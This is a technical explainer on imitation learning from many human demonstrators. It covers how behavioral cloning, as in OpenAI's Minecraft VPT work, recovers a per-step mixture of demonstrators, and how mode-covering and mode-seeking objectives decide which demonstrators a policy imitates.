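# What a Policy Trained on Many Different Human Demonstrators Represents

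## How a policy is learned from recordings of many people

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a computer learns to act from recordings of people acting. Researchers have used it to fly aircraft, steer cars, and play board games and video games. The main alternative, reinforcement learning, has the computer try different actions and strengthens those that earn a reward, which works poorly when the reward comes only after thousands of correct moves in a row. Imitation learning avoids that problem because the people in the recordings already know roughly what to do. But a large collection contains the behavior of hundreds or thousands of people, from beginners to experts, many of whom had different goals. Training combines all of this behavior into one program, which raises the question of whose behavior the program reproduces.

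A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action based on what the agent has observed so far. In a video game, the observations are the frames on the screen and the actions are keypresses and mouse movements. To play, the computer draws an action from the policy's probabilities, carries it out, receives the next frame and repeats. A demonstrator is a person whose recorded behavior is in the training data. A demonstration, or trajectory, is one such recording. It consists of the observations o_1, o_2 and so on, together with the action a_t that the person took at each step t.

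The simplest way to get a policy out of demonstrations is behavioral cloning: adjust the policy until it gives high probability to the actions people took in the recorded situations. For a recording of T steps, training minimizes

L(θ) = −[ log π_θ(a_1 | o_1) + log π_θ(a_2 | o_1, o_2) + … + log π_θ(a_T | o_1, …, o_T) ]

Here π_θ is the policy, and θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the neural network that computes it. Each term is the penalty for one step. If the policy gave probability 0.9 to the key the player pressed, the penalty is about 0.11. At probability 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. Training changes θ a little at a time to reduce the total penalty over all the recordings.

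The formula doesn't include who acted or whether the action helped. A beginner's fumbled keypress and an expert's precise one each add one term, with equal weight. A person's share of the terms depends on how many hours they upload, so someone who uploads 500 hours of play contributes a hundred times as many terms as someone who uploads five.

A cloned policy is often a starting point for further training. A policy cloned from broad human data for this purpose is called a behavior prior. Later training sharpens or redirects the behavior it has already learned, just as later training turns a language model trained on web text into a chatbot.

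### Getting actions out of video

Computing the loss requires the actions a_t, which most recordings do not contain. Text is an exception because the words are the writer's actions. Online platforms for chess, Go and the strategy game StarCraft also store every move. A video of someone playing a game or using a computer stores only the picture. For example, it may show a tree falling in the game but not record that the player was pressing the left mouse button.

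An inverse dynamics model supplies missing action labels by inferring which action a person took from the video frames before and after it. Standard Intelligence's announcement *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* gives the example that if a "K" appears on the screen, the user very probably pressed the K key. Copying text is harder to label because the copy command changes nothing visible, so the model has to use later frames that show the user pasting.

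The labeling model differs from a policy only in that it estimates a_t from the full recording o_1, …, o_T, while a policy must choose a_t from the observations so far, o_1, …, o_t. Suppose a player is standing in front of a tree. The policy must spread its probability over chopping, walking past and opening the inventory, which amounts to predicting what the player wants. The labeling model also receives the next frames, which show cracks spreading across the trunk, so it can infer the action just from how the game responds to a mouse button. Differences between people should therefore matter little at the labeling step, but they fully affect the policy when it learns from the labels.

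### Video PreTraining, step by step

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI were the first to apply this method at large scale, in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022). They used Minecraft, a game in which players roam a randomly generated world of blocks, gather materials and craft them into tools and buildings. The game has no set objective, so it is a good place to find people doing different things.

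The team first searched the web for videos with phrases such as "minecraft survival for noobs" and "minecraft survival learning to play". The search found about 270,000 hours of video, and filtering for clean footage of the game's standard survival mode left about 70,000. Many of the search phrases are for beginner tutorials, whose makers presumably know the game well, while others would bring in people who are still learning the game.

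OpenAI next trained the labeling model on 1,962 hours of Minecraft play by contractors. It hired them through a freelancing site at $20 an hour, told applicants they needed no prior experience of the game, and picked the first ten at random. A modified copy of the game recorded their screens, keypresses and mouse movements. The model takes in 128 consecutive frames, a little over six seconds, and predicts the action at each frame. On contractor play held back from training, it predicted 90.6% of keypresses correctly and accounted for 97% of the variance in mouse movement. It was also about a hundred times more data-efficient than a policy cloned from the same recordings, which fits the argument that game mechanics are simpler than human behavior.

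The 90.6% accuracy should be read with some caution. *Pixels to Keys* (Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues, 2026), which studied the same labeling problem in a racing game, points out that overall accuracy can hide failures on rare actions. A Minecraft player holds down the forward key for long stretches and seldom presses the key that drops an item, so a labeling model could miss most of the drops with almost no effect on its overall accuracy. The test also covered only contractors, not the people in the web videos.

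With the labeling model fixed, the team ran it over the 70,000 hours. The model processed each video in overlapping windows, and the team kept only the predictions for the middle half of each window, because frames near the end have few later frames to inform the prediction. This produced a huge set of demonstrations with estimated rather than recorded actions.

The last step was ordinary behavioral cloning on those estimated actions. The policy has half a billion parameters and trained for about nine days on 720 graphics processors. It acts 20 times a second, or 72,000 times an hour, through the same mouse and keyboard controls that people use. It learned to chop trees, craft planks, swim, hunt animals and raid villages for rare items, but it crafted far less often than the contractors did.

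Baker and colleagues tracked the policy's loss on the contractors' play, which it never trained on. After seven of the thirty passes through the web data, that loss began to rise, while the loss on web videos kept falling. They suggest that the contractors may play differently from people who post videos, or that the web footage may simply look different. If the first explanation is right, the policy was learning to imitate the people who post videos more closely and the contractors less closely.

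Baker and colleagues then used the cloned policy as a behavior prior for reinforcement learning, to try to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe. This requires many steps and often takes a proficient player over 20 minutes. A policy that started from random settings never learned to collect logs reliably. One that started from the clone got as far as mining iron ore and building furnaces, and with extra cloning on videos of the early game it sometimes made the pickaxe. The demonstrators' habits therefore still shape the result after imitation stops, because they determine which actions the policy is likely to try.

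Another family of methods starts without recorded keypresses and learns latent actions. One network compresses the change between two frames into a short code, and another predicts the second frame from the first frame and the code, so the code comes to stand in for the action. However, the code can also capture changes the person did not cause, such as movement in the background. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this weakness mathematically.

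The VPT recipe is still in use, on a much larger scale. In 2026 Standard Intelligence trained a labeling model on 40,000 hours of contractors' screen recordings, used it to label a corpus of 11 million hours, and trained a general computer-use policy on part of the result. The company found that policies trained on estimated labels were better at general mouse control than policies trained on the contractors' true labels, apparently because more video was available. They improved more slowly at typing, which the company attributes to noise from the labeling model.

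*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla et al., 2026) reads players' actions off the screen. Some players overlay their videos with a picture of a game controller that lights up as they press its buttons. The team collected 71,000 hours of such videos from 818 creators and kept 40,000 hours, across more than 1,000 games. These overlays were first used mainly by speedrunners, who try to finish a game as fast as possible, and later spread to casual players. The team trained a single policy on videos from both groups.

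### Skill, style and goal

People in such a collection can differ in skill, in style or in goal, and it helps to keep these apart.

Skill is how well someone achieves what they are trying to do. OpenAI asked some of its contractors to start with nothing and craft a diamond pickaxe within 20 minutes, and fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. Luck played some part because every world is different, but everyone had the same aim and it is clear which attempts went better.

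Style is a difference between ways of acting that work about equally well. To make a crafting table in Minecraft, one player drags planks into a grid and another clicks on the table in the game's recipe book. Both end up with the same table, but their mouse movements have little in common.

A demonstrator's goal is what the person is trying to bring about. Some contractors were told to collect as much wood as possible. Others had ten minutes to build a basic house, and in the early months contractors were asked only to "play the survival mode of Minecraft like you normally would." A wood collector and a house builder will both chop the same tree, but a few minutes later the collector is still chopping while the builder is laying a wall. They can't be ranked on a single scale from worse to better because they are trying to achieve different things.

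It is not always clear whether demonstrators differ in skill, habit or goal. Many of the house builders spent their first two minutes making stone tools before they gathered any building material, which could be a matter of taste or something experienced players know to do. Behavioral cloning does not make this distinction. The loss depends only on the frame and the action, so when two people act differently in the same situation, it does not indicate whether one of them was clumsy, had other habits, or wanted something else.

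### Three candidate answers

Suppose, then, that a policy has trained on all these players and starts a new game. Whom does it play like?

The policy might play like one person throughout, with that person's abilities, habits and aims. The cloning loss doesn't single out any player, so this would have to result from the choice of data, the way the computer picks actions, or an extra input that identifies a player.

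The policy might play like a player drawn at random from the recordings. If 70% of the players in some situation chop the tree and 30% walk on, the policy chops 70% of the time. This is the natural reading of "learning the distribution of human behavior", but it doesn't specify when the policy draws a player. A policy that in effect draws one player at the start and sticks with that player will produce a believable hour of Minecraft, but one that draws a new player twenty times a second may not.

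Or the policy might show a blend that no player shows. Baker and colleagues give the example of a situation where half of the players press forward and attack together, and the other half press left and drop together. A policy that decides about each key separately can do no better than press each of the four keys half the time. That makes 16 combinations equally likely, and players use only two of them, so seven times out of eight the policy does something that nobody did. The team saw this effect in practice when they trained a key-by-key policy on data from which they had removed every step without any input, and it still often pressed nothing. VPT's main model avoids most of this by choosing among 8,461 whole combinations of keys.

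That repair works only within a single moment. Over a longer stretch, a policy can choose actions that are each plausible for a human but add up to a session no person would play. Minecraft players press nothing about 35% of the time, while they wait for something or get a glass of water. Early versions of the VPT policy, trained to imitate these players before the team thinned out the idle steps, were often idle more than 95% of the time.

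## The mixture of demonstrators that behavioral cloning recovers

A policy may idle far more than the players it learned from because it blends many people together or because it fits them badly. To separate these causes, suppose an idealized policy has unlimited data and fits the recordings perfectly, but has no memory. It chooses each action using only the current situation, called the state and written s.

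### From the loss to the mixture

A memoryless policy has one set of action probabilities for each state, so training can settle each state separately. Take all the recorded steps in which players stood in front of a certain tree, and let f be the fraction of them in which the player pressed the attack button. If the policy attacks with probability q, its average penalty there is

−[ f log q + (1 − f) log(1 − q) ]

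The penalty's derivative with respect to q is zero only at q = f, so the penalty is lowest when the policy copies the recorded frequency. With f = 0.7, the penalty is 0.61 at q = 0.7, 0.69 at q = 0.5, and 0.93 for a more decisive policy with q = 0.95. Copying the recorded frequencies also gives the lowest penalty when there are many actions.

Several people contributed to that fraction. Let π_i(a | s) be the probability that person i takes action a in state s, and let N_i(s) be the number of recorded steps that person i spent in that state. Person i then took action a there about N_i(s) π_i(a | s) times. Adding this up over all k people and dividing by the total number of steps gives the fitted policy:

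π(a | s) = w_1(s) π_1(a | s) + … + w_k(s) π_k(a | s)

w_i(s) = N_i(s) / ( N_1(s) + … + N_k(s) )

This is the per-step mixture. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) gives the same formula for data pooled from several sources, such as different users. The weight w_i(s) is then the probability that person i was acting, given that someone had reached state s. In effect, the policy picks a person at random with these probabilities, acts as that person for one step, and then picks again in the next state.

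Each demonstrator's weight in the mixture changes from state to state. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) gives the example of lawyers, who are more likely than other people to comment on legal questions and so have more influence on what a language model writes about the law. In Minecraft, a beginner who never digs deep enough to find diamonds adds nothing to the policy's probabilities in a diamond mine. The policy can therefore look quite skilled in the late game even if most uploads come from beginners.

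### Why frequent and slow players count for more

N_i(s) is the number of sessions person i recorded, multiplied by the average number of steps they spend in state s per session. The mixture therefore gives more weight to people who recorded more sessions and to people who play slowly.

Suppose an expert and a novice upload the same number of sessions, and in each session the player opens a furnace menu and eventually presses the same button. At 20 steps per second, the expert presses it on the 20th step, one second after the menu opens. The novice reads everything first and presses it on the 200th step. The menu looks the same throughout, so the policy presses the button with the same probability at every step. One session from each player gives a total of 220 steps at the menu, of which 200, or 91%, come from the novice. Two of the 220 steps are button presses, so the probability is 1/110.

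The policy waits 110 steps on average, halfway between 20 and 200. If both players had counted equally at each step, their pressing rates of 1/20 and 1/200 would have averaged 0.0275, for a mean wait of about 36 steps. The extra weight on the novice therefore makes the policy's average wait match the average of the two players' waits. But the policy's waits vary much more than either player's. It presses within the first 20 steps about 17% of the time, and about 16% of the time it is still waiting after 200 steps, longer than either player ever waited.

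Theoretical work sometimes leaves these weights out. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) assume that every expert labels the same situations and is equally likely to label any given one, so the fitted model is a plain average of the experts. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, and it is reasonable for studying how averaging affects errors. It is less suitable for game recordings, where the players determine which situations they end up in and how long they stay there.

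### Three things people call a blend

Suppose a robot has an obstacle directly ahead. Half of its demonstrators steered 30 degrees left around it, and half steered 30 degrees right.

A whole-trajectory mixture draws one demonstrator at the start of each run and acts as that person to the end. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) call this a "mixed policy" in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*. Half of the mixture's runs pass on the left and half on the right, and each run could have come from a real person.

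A per-step mixture samples a demonstrator again at every step. Each steering command is still one that some demonstrator gave in that state, but the whole sequence may be one that no single demonstrator gave.

A policy that outputs a single steering angle u, and is trained to minimize the squared distance to the recorded angles, can average the demonstrators' actions into a command that none of them gave. If half the demonstrators steer around an obstacle at −30° and half at 30°, the average penalty is ½(u + 30)² + ½(u − 30)². This is smallest at u = 0, so the robot drives straight into the obstacle. *Chain-of-Thought Predictive Control*, a 2023 paper on robot imitation, rightly treats this as a separate problem from conflicts between demonstrators. A policy can avoid averaging by giving a probability to each possible command, as VPT does with whole key combinations, but it is then a per-step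 mixture, with whatever problems that brings.

Averaging can also recur after training, because some robot systems smooth their movements by combining each new plan with the one already under way. If the old plan approaches a package from the left and the new one from the right, the combined plan may do neither properly. *SegDiff* (2026) handles this by discarding the old plan when the two conflict.

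In this literature, "policy averaging" usually means averaging the demonstrators' action probabilities, which gives the per-step mixture. If half the demonstrators go left and half go right, the averaged policy picks left or right with equal probability. Averaging the actions themselves would make it go straight ahead.

### Two people and n junctions

The difference between the two mixtures grows with the length of the task. Suppose two people walk through a park with n junctions in a row, where the path splits in two at each junction and the branches meet again before the next one. One person always goes left and the other always goes right. They record the same number of walks, and each junction looks the same whichever branch the walker took to reach it.

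At every junction, half of the recorded steps go left, so the fitted policy goes left with probability ½. This matches the data exactly. But the policy flips its coin independently n times, which makes all 2^n routes equally likely. Only the all-left route and the all-right route belong to a real person, so the share of its walks that either person could have made is

2 × (½)^n = 2^(1−n)

If both people recorded the same number of walks, half of the policy's walks match one of the two people when there are two junctions, and about 0.2% do when there are ten. If one person recorded more walks than the other, the share still falls as junctions are added, but more slowly. When the left-going person recorded a share p of the walks, the policy goes left with probability p at each junction, and the share of its walks that match one of the two people over n junctions is p^n + (1 − p)^n.

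| Junctions | Real routes, equal data | Real routes, 90% of the data from one person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 82% |
| 5 | 6.25% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 35% |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 12% |

A whole-trajectory mixture trained on the same recordings would score 100% in every row. But counting turns at individual junctions could not distinguish it from the per-step mixture, because both turn left at each junction with the same frequency.

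The example depends on the paths rejoining. If the left branch led to a separate part of the park, only the person who went left would appear in the recordings from there. That person's weight in the mixture would be 1, so the policy would keep following their route even without a memory of its earlier actions. A policy that samples from the mixture at each step therefore stays on a route while the state identifies that route, and samples a route again where the routes look alike.

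Ghugare and colleagues prove the general point with a world of five states. One demonstrator passes through state 2 and another reaches state 4, and their routes cross at state 3. No demonstrator travels from state 2 to state 4, however many recordings they make, but the cloned policy sometimes does. This is useful if the task is to get from state 2 to state 4. However, the policy combines routes by chance, and it produces useless new routes just as readily.

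### Does this happen to real robots?

*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tests several cloned policies on a task in which a robot arm pushes a T-shaped block onto a target and can go around the block on either side. One policy, BET, could represent both routes but did not keep to one within a run. The paper explains that if a policy draws each action independently, consecutive actions can come from different routes, and the arm jitters between them. Two other policies favored one side. The paper's own policy predicts a sequence of actions at once and carries out several before planning again. It used both routes across runs but kept to one within each run.

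*IMLE Policy* (2025) describes such switching as a challenge for any model that accurately captures several ways of acting, which fits the derivation above. Matching the frequencies at each step more closely doesn't remove the switching. Some evidence also links inconsistency to failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) compares the action sequences a policy predicts at successive moments and finds that disagreement between them accumulates faster in runs that fail.

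The harm from switching can be overstated, however. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested the common belief that predicting action sequences helps because it commits a policy to one way of acting. They trained policies on 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. A policy that chose a new action at every step, but based it on an observation from several steps earlier, did at least as well as one that carried out whole sequences. They also found that their policies rarely had several distinct ways of acting. So in short tasks that most people do in roughly the same way, the per-step mixture may have few points where switching could cause errors, though an hour of Minecraft presumably has many more.

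### What the mixture preserves

The junction policy gets every frequency right even though it gets nearly every route wrong. This follows from a general theorem, which *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021) attributes to Martin Puterman's textbook on decision processes. The theorem requires a Markov environment, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action, and a policy that observes the full state.

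The theorem concerns a policy's occupancy x(s, a), the average number of times the policy takes action a in state s during a session. Syed and colleagues give a short, three-step proof that every whole-trajectory mixture has the same occupancy as some memoryless policy.

1. The expected number of visits to a state equals the probability of starting there plus the expected number of arrivals from other states. In a Markov environment, those arrivals depend only on how often the policy takes each action in each state. So each demonstrator's x obeys a set of linear equations.
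2. An average of solutions to these linear equations is also a solution. The crowd's average occupancy therefore obeys them too.
3. Any non-negative solution x is the occupancy of a memoryless policy, which takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x(s, b) over all actions b.

If we put the crowd's average occupancy into the ratio in step 3, we get the number of times people took action a in state s divided by the number of steps they spent in s. This is the per-step mixture, so a perfect clone visits each state and takes each action there as often as the crowd does on average.

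Syed and colleagues discount later visits by a fixed factor per step, whereas ordinary cloning weights all steps equally. The argument still works for sessions that end when the player reaches a final state. If a clock ends them, the policy also needs to observe the clock. Mansour (1999), in *Markovian Policy*, proves the clock version by induction. The policy and the crowd start in the same state. If they have the same probability of being in each state at step t − 1, and the policy acts there with the crowd's frequencies for that step, they also have the same probability of being in each state at step t.

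If a session's reward is a sum of amounts R(s, a), one for each step, its expected value is the sum of R(s, a) x(s, a) over all states and actions. Equal occupancy gives equal expected reward, so the clone earns, on average, exactly what the demonstrators averaged per session. Suppose each left turn in the park earns one coin. One person earns n coins and the other earns none, so the clone earns n/2 on average, an amount neither person ever earned. The clone can't earn more on average than the best demonstrator, at least while it samples from the learned probabilities unchanged.

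The theorem still applies when demonstrators have memory, as long as the environment is Markov and the policy observes the whole state. This matters because people do have memory. Lazzati and colleagues found that a person's action was easier to predict from the camera image ten steps earlier than from the current one, which couldn't happen if people responded only to what was in front of them at that moment.

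*Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to robots that move continuously and to policies that fit the data only approximately. With low-level controllers that pull the robot back toward the demonstrated path, cloning can match the demonstrators' distribution of states and actions at each time step. This limits how much the policy and the demonstrators can differ on any reasonably smooth cost that adds up over time. Matching whole sequences of actions requires stronger conditions.

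### Where video breaks the premises

A video frame shows only part of the state. A Minecraft frame, for example, leaves out what is behind the player and what is inside a closed chest, and the player may remember both. The theorem still holds when the hidden facts are about the person, such as their tastes, because those facts affect the world only through the person's actions. But when a hidden fact about the world determines which action is right, a policy that copies the frequencies of actions no longer matches its actions to that fact.

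Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, illustrate this with a row of N doors. The first door hides a reward of 1 behind a combination lock. One of the others hides a reward of 2, and the rest carry a penalty of 2. The teacher knows where the reward of 2 is and always opens that door. The student sees only closed doors, so it can best imitate the teacher by opening the unlocked doors at random, each as often as the teacher does. With four doors, the teacher earns 2 every time and the student loses two thirds of a point on average. The student would have done better to work out the combination, which the teacher never demonstrated.

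Weihs and colleagues prove that in general the student learns the teacher's action probabilities averaged over everything the student can't observe. In another of their examples, a student that can see only a short distance has to find a goal at one end of a corridor. The teacher sees the goal and walks straight to it, so the student learns to go left or right with equal probability at every step until it sees an end. If it has to travel nine squares to see an end, this random walk takes 81 steps on average. According to *RAIL* (2026), the gap between student and teacher disappears if the student's observation accounts for everything that affects the teacher's choice.

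A second premise is that the policy fits the demonstrations perfectly. At 20 steps per second, a policy that errs on one step in a thousand has about a 70% chance of making at least one error within a minute. As Block and colleagues point out, an error can take the policy to a state that nobody recorded, where it makes even larger errors. In such a state every N_i(s) is zero, so the weights are undefined (zero divided by zero), and the policy's behavior depends on how the network generalizes rather than on any demonstrator.

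Had the premises held, the idle Minecraft policy would have pressed nothing for about 35% of its steps, the same as its players, whether or not it had memory. Blending alone can't raise that to 95%, so the excess must come from a poor fit, from information missing from the screen, or from both. The policy may, for example, stop where no player would have, then keep idling because the screen doesn't change. Chi and colleagues describe a similar problem in robots, where two of the older methods they tested often got stuck unless someone had removed the pauses from the demonstrations.

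The theorem also assumes that rewards add up step by step, but many human goals depend on the whole path. Suppose the left branches in the park hold pieces of one jigsaw puzzle and the right branches hold pieces of another. Each person comes home with a complete puzzle every time. With ten junctions, the clone completes a puzzle on only one walk in 512, even though it picks up each piece as often as the crowd does. A deadline can also make success depend on the whole path. If the furnace menu closed after 200 steps, both players would always press the button in time, but the clone would fail on 16% of its attempts.

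Both failures disappear if the state includes what the goal depends on. A walker who can look into the bag sees which puzzle is under way. Only the left-going person ever carried left-hand pieces, so a walker who follows the per-step mixture and sees left-hand pieces in the bag keeps collecting them. A visible timer would fix the furnace example in the same way. Memory can also replace a visible cue. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) restates a classical result in game theory that a policy using the full history can reproduce the whole-trajectory mixture exactly.

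Blending demonstrators does little harm when a memoryless policy is gathering wood, because each log counts by itself and it doesn't matter who would have chopped the next tree. The blend does real harm when the policy is building a house that two people would have built to different plans, if it is facing a blank stretch of wall and nothing in view shows which plan it has been following.

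## Mode-covering and mode-seeking training objectives

The idealized policy of the last section matched every recorded frequency exactly, but many real policies can't. A policy that outputs a single steering angle, for example, can't reproduce a split between demonstrators who steer left and those who steer right, however long it trains. The training objective determines whether such a policy takes actions no demonstrator took or omits actions that some of them took.

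### Two directions of one measure

In a given state, let p(a) be the share of recorded steps in which people took action a, and let q(a) be the probability that the policy gives to a. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much two distributions differ. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, and it has two directions:

forward: D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) )

reverse: D(q‖p) = Σ q(a) log( q(a) / p(a) )

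Forward KL divergence averages over the actions people took, while reverse KL divergence averages over those the policy takes. Both are measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms.

Behavioral cloning minimizes the forward divergence. Its average penalty in a state is −Σ p(a) log q(a), which equals D(p‖q) plus the entropy of the people's behavior, −Σ p(a) log p(a). The entropy depends only on the recordings, so training can reduce only the divergence. In the earlier example where 70% of players attack a tree, the entropy is 0.61 nats, which is why the penalty never fell below 0.61. The policy that attacked 95% of the time had a penalty of 0.93, so its forward divergence was 0.32.

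Suppose a policy always attacks. The 30% of players who walked on contribute 0.3 × log(0.3/0) to the forward divergence, which makes it infinite. The reverse divergence is only log(1/0.7) = 0.36, because the sum has no term for an action the policy never takes. A second policy copies the 70/30 split 90% of the time and jumps the other 10%. Its forward divergence is only log(1/0.9) = 0.11, but its reverse divergence is infinite because no player jumped.

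A mode is a peak of a probability distribution, here one distinct way of acting in a situation. The forward divergence is mode-covering because it heavily penalizes a policy for leaving out something people do, while the reverse divergence is mode-seeking because it heavily penalizes a policy for doing something people don't do. Both are zero when q = p, so the choice between them matters only if the policy can't match the demonstrators' distribution or training ends before it does.

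### One bell curve for two groups of drivers

Suppose that, to avoid an obstacle, half of the demonstrators steer at an angle of about −1 and half at about +1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each group. The policy is a single Gaussian, or bell curve, with a trainable mean and variance.

Under the forward divergence, the best Gaussian has the same mean and variance as the demonstrators' commands. The mean is 0. The variance is 1.01, with 0.01 from the spread within each group and 1 from the distance between each group and the overall mean. The policy's most likely command is therefore to drive straight at the obstacle, which is ten within-group standard deviations from either group's mean. Only about 29% of the policy's commands fall within 0.3 of −1 or +1, compared with 99.7% of the demonstrators' commands.

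Under the reverse divergence, the best Gaussian matches one group, for example with mean +1 and variance 0.01. Over the steering values this policy produces, q is twice as high as p, because p places half its probability on the other group. The divergence is therefore log 2, or about 0.69 nats. This is the entire penalty for ignoring half the demonstrators, and it would be the same if they had steered at −5 instead of −1.

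| Policy | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian, mean 0, variance 1.01 | 1.61 | 18.2 |
| One Gaussian, mean +1, variance 0.01 | 99.3 | 0.69 |
| Two Gaussians, at −1 and +1 | 0 | 0 |

Squared error is a special case of the forward divergence. As Shafiullah, Cui and colleagues (2022) note in *Behavior Transformers*, minimizing squared error is the same as maximizing the likelihood of a Gaussian with a fixed spread. The averaging described in the last section therefore results from combining a mode-covering objective with a policy that has only one peak.

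The direction also matters for whole trajectories. In the earlier park with ten junctions, the per-step mixture gives each of the two people's routes a probability of 1/1,024. The forward divergence between the crowd's routes and the policy's is log(½ × 1,024), or 6.2 nats, and no memoryless policy that treats the junctions alike can do better. The reverse divergence is infinite because the policy takes routes that neither person took. A memoryless policy that always goes left lowers it to 0.69 nats. Seeking modes over whole routes would thus make the policy imitate one person throughout and never the other.

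### Adversarial imitation

Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, put many imitation methods into one family. An f-divergence has the form

D_f(p, q) = Σ q(a) f( p(a) / q(a) )

where f is a convex function. Setting f(u) = u log u gives the forward divergence, and f(u) = −log u gives the reverse. Another choice gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far p and q each are from their average, m = ½(p + q):

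JS(p, q) = ½ D(p‖m) + ½ D(q‖m)

This can't exceed log 2, so neither leaving people out nor doing something new has an unlimited cost.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), introduced by Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon in 2016, minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, usually with an added reward for varied behavior. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the demonstrators' state–action pairs from the policy's. Reinforcement learning then rewards the policy for pairs that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrators'. Unlike cloning, GAIL requires running the policy in the environment during training, and it compares how often the policy and the demonstrators reach each state as well as what they do there.

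Researchers have disagreed about whether GAIL is mode-seeking. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, described GAIL and a related method, AIRL, as more mode-seeking than cloning. To test whether this explains why such methods beat cloning when demonstrations are few, they built FAIRL, a version of AIRL that minimizes the forward divergence instead of the reverse. With four demonstrations of a simulated running robot, cloning scored −62, AIRL 8,043 and FAIRL 7,924. Since AIRL and FAIRL scored similarly, the advantage came mainly from matching the states that the demonstrators visited. The experiment couldn't show whether mode-seeking helps with varied demonstrators, because all the demonstrations for each task came from a trained policy rather than from different people.

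Ke and colleagues' tests suggest that GAIL does not reliably seek modes. In one, an expert chooses actions a and b equally often and never chooses c. The learner picks one of three policies: always a, always b, or a mixed policy that sometimes chooses c. The forward divergence favored the mixed policy, the reverse divergence favored a single action, and Jensen–Shannon fell in between. In a small grid with an undesirable square in the middle, Jensen–Shannon and the forward divergence both led to a policy that blended the two routes around it.

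Whether GAIL covers or seeks modes depends on the data and on which policies are available. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a 2025 survey, states that GAIL averages over different strategies, which is too strong as a general rule. In the three-action example, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is lower for the mixed policy only if that policy chooses c less than half the time. For the drivers, the divergence is about 0.40 for the wide Gaussian and 0.22 for the Gaussian on one group, so minimizing it means leaving out half of the drivers.

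Mode-seeking objectives are also harder to use than cloning. Arumugam, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Reparameterized Variational Divergence Minimization for Stable Imitation*, found that minimizing f-divergences through reinforcement learning is prone to numerical instability. When Ke and colleagues ran larger simulations, training often got stuck until they mixed in some of the task's true reward, which pure imitation isn't supposed to need. Those simulations also used demonstrations with only one mode, so they provide little evidence about how the method would handle many different human demonstrators.

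### Which people a mode-seeking objective keeps

Ke and colleagues argue that dropping modes is often fine. A car needs only one way around a tree, and a car that always turns left is still doing something a demonstrator did. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) also favors the reverse divergence, because averaging can be dangerous. But this argument holds only if every mode is acceptable. The reverse divergence depends only on p and q, so it doesn't account for who drives well or where anyone wants to go.

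If the policy can match either group's distribution of actions, matching the larger group gives the lower divergence. With 90% of drivers on the right, imitating them gives a divergence of log(1/0.9) = 0.11 nats, while imitating the other 10% gives 2.30 nats. But a policy that starts close to the smaller group may stay there, because any small move away from it increases the divergence. Ke and colleagues note that which group the policy ends up imitating depends on where training starts as well as on the size of the groups.

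A policy trained with a mode-seeking objective can imitate a minority of demonstrators because its shape fits them better. Suppose 60% of the drivers are experts whose steering is centered on −1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and 40% are novices whose steering is centered on +1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The policy is a Gaussian with its standard deviation fixed at 0.1, trained to minimize reverse KL divergence. If it imitates the experts, the divergence is about 1.16 nats, of which log(1/0.6) = 0.51 comes from leaving out the novices and 0.65 from the poor fit. If it imitates the novices, whose spread it matches exactly, the divergence is only log(1/0.4) = 0.92, so it learns to imitate them. If the experts were instead the 40% with the narrower spread, the policy would imitate the experts for the same reason.

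The same arithmetic applies when people have different goals. If wood collectors and house builders stand in front of the same tree, a mode-seeking objective may keep only one group's behavior, regardless of whose goal is better. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) observe in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* that many methods implicitly assume a single expert, and that with several experts someone has to decide whom to imitate or how to combine them. Choosing a divergence doesn't settle that question, and neither does lowering the temperature after training, which also favors the largest peaks.

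### Policies with room for several modes

A policy that can represent two peaks can avoid both averaging the demonstrators and leaving some of them out. With one Gaussian on each group of drivers, the mode-covering and mode-seeking divergences are both zero, so ordinary cloning reproduces the two groups in their original proportions and never steers at the obstacle.

VPT allows several peaks by giving each key combination its own probability. Doing the same for a robot arm is unwieldy, because dividing the movement of each of seven joints into ten bins makes ten million combinations. A policy can instead output a Gaussian mixture, which combines several bell curves, each with its own mean, spread and weight.

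Behavior Transformer combines the two ideas. It first groups the recorded actions into k clusters. A transformer, the kind of network used in language models, then takes recent observations and predicts a probability for each cluster, along with a correction that turns the cluster's center into a precise action. Of these corrections, training penalizes only the one for the cluster containing the recorded action. The policy can therefore average actions within a cluster but not across clusters, so left and right are not averaged together if they are in different clusters.

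Shafiullah and colleagues train the cluster probabilities with focal loss, which reduces the penalty on choices the policy already considers likely. With the loss's exponent set to 2, the policy would assign a probability of about 58% to a choice that 70% of people make, so the minority would get more weight than its share of the data.

In one simulated task, an arm has to push two blocks into two squares, and the demonstrations vary in which block comes first and where each one goes. Behavior Transformer pushed both blocks into the squares in 71% of runs, while none of the six other methods tested ever did. Some of the others kept switching between modes.

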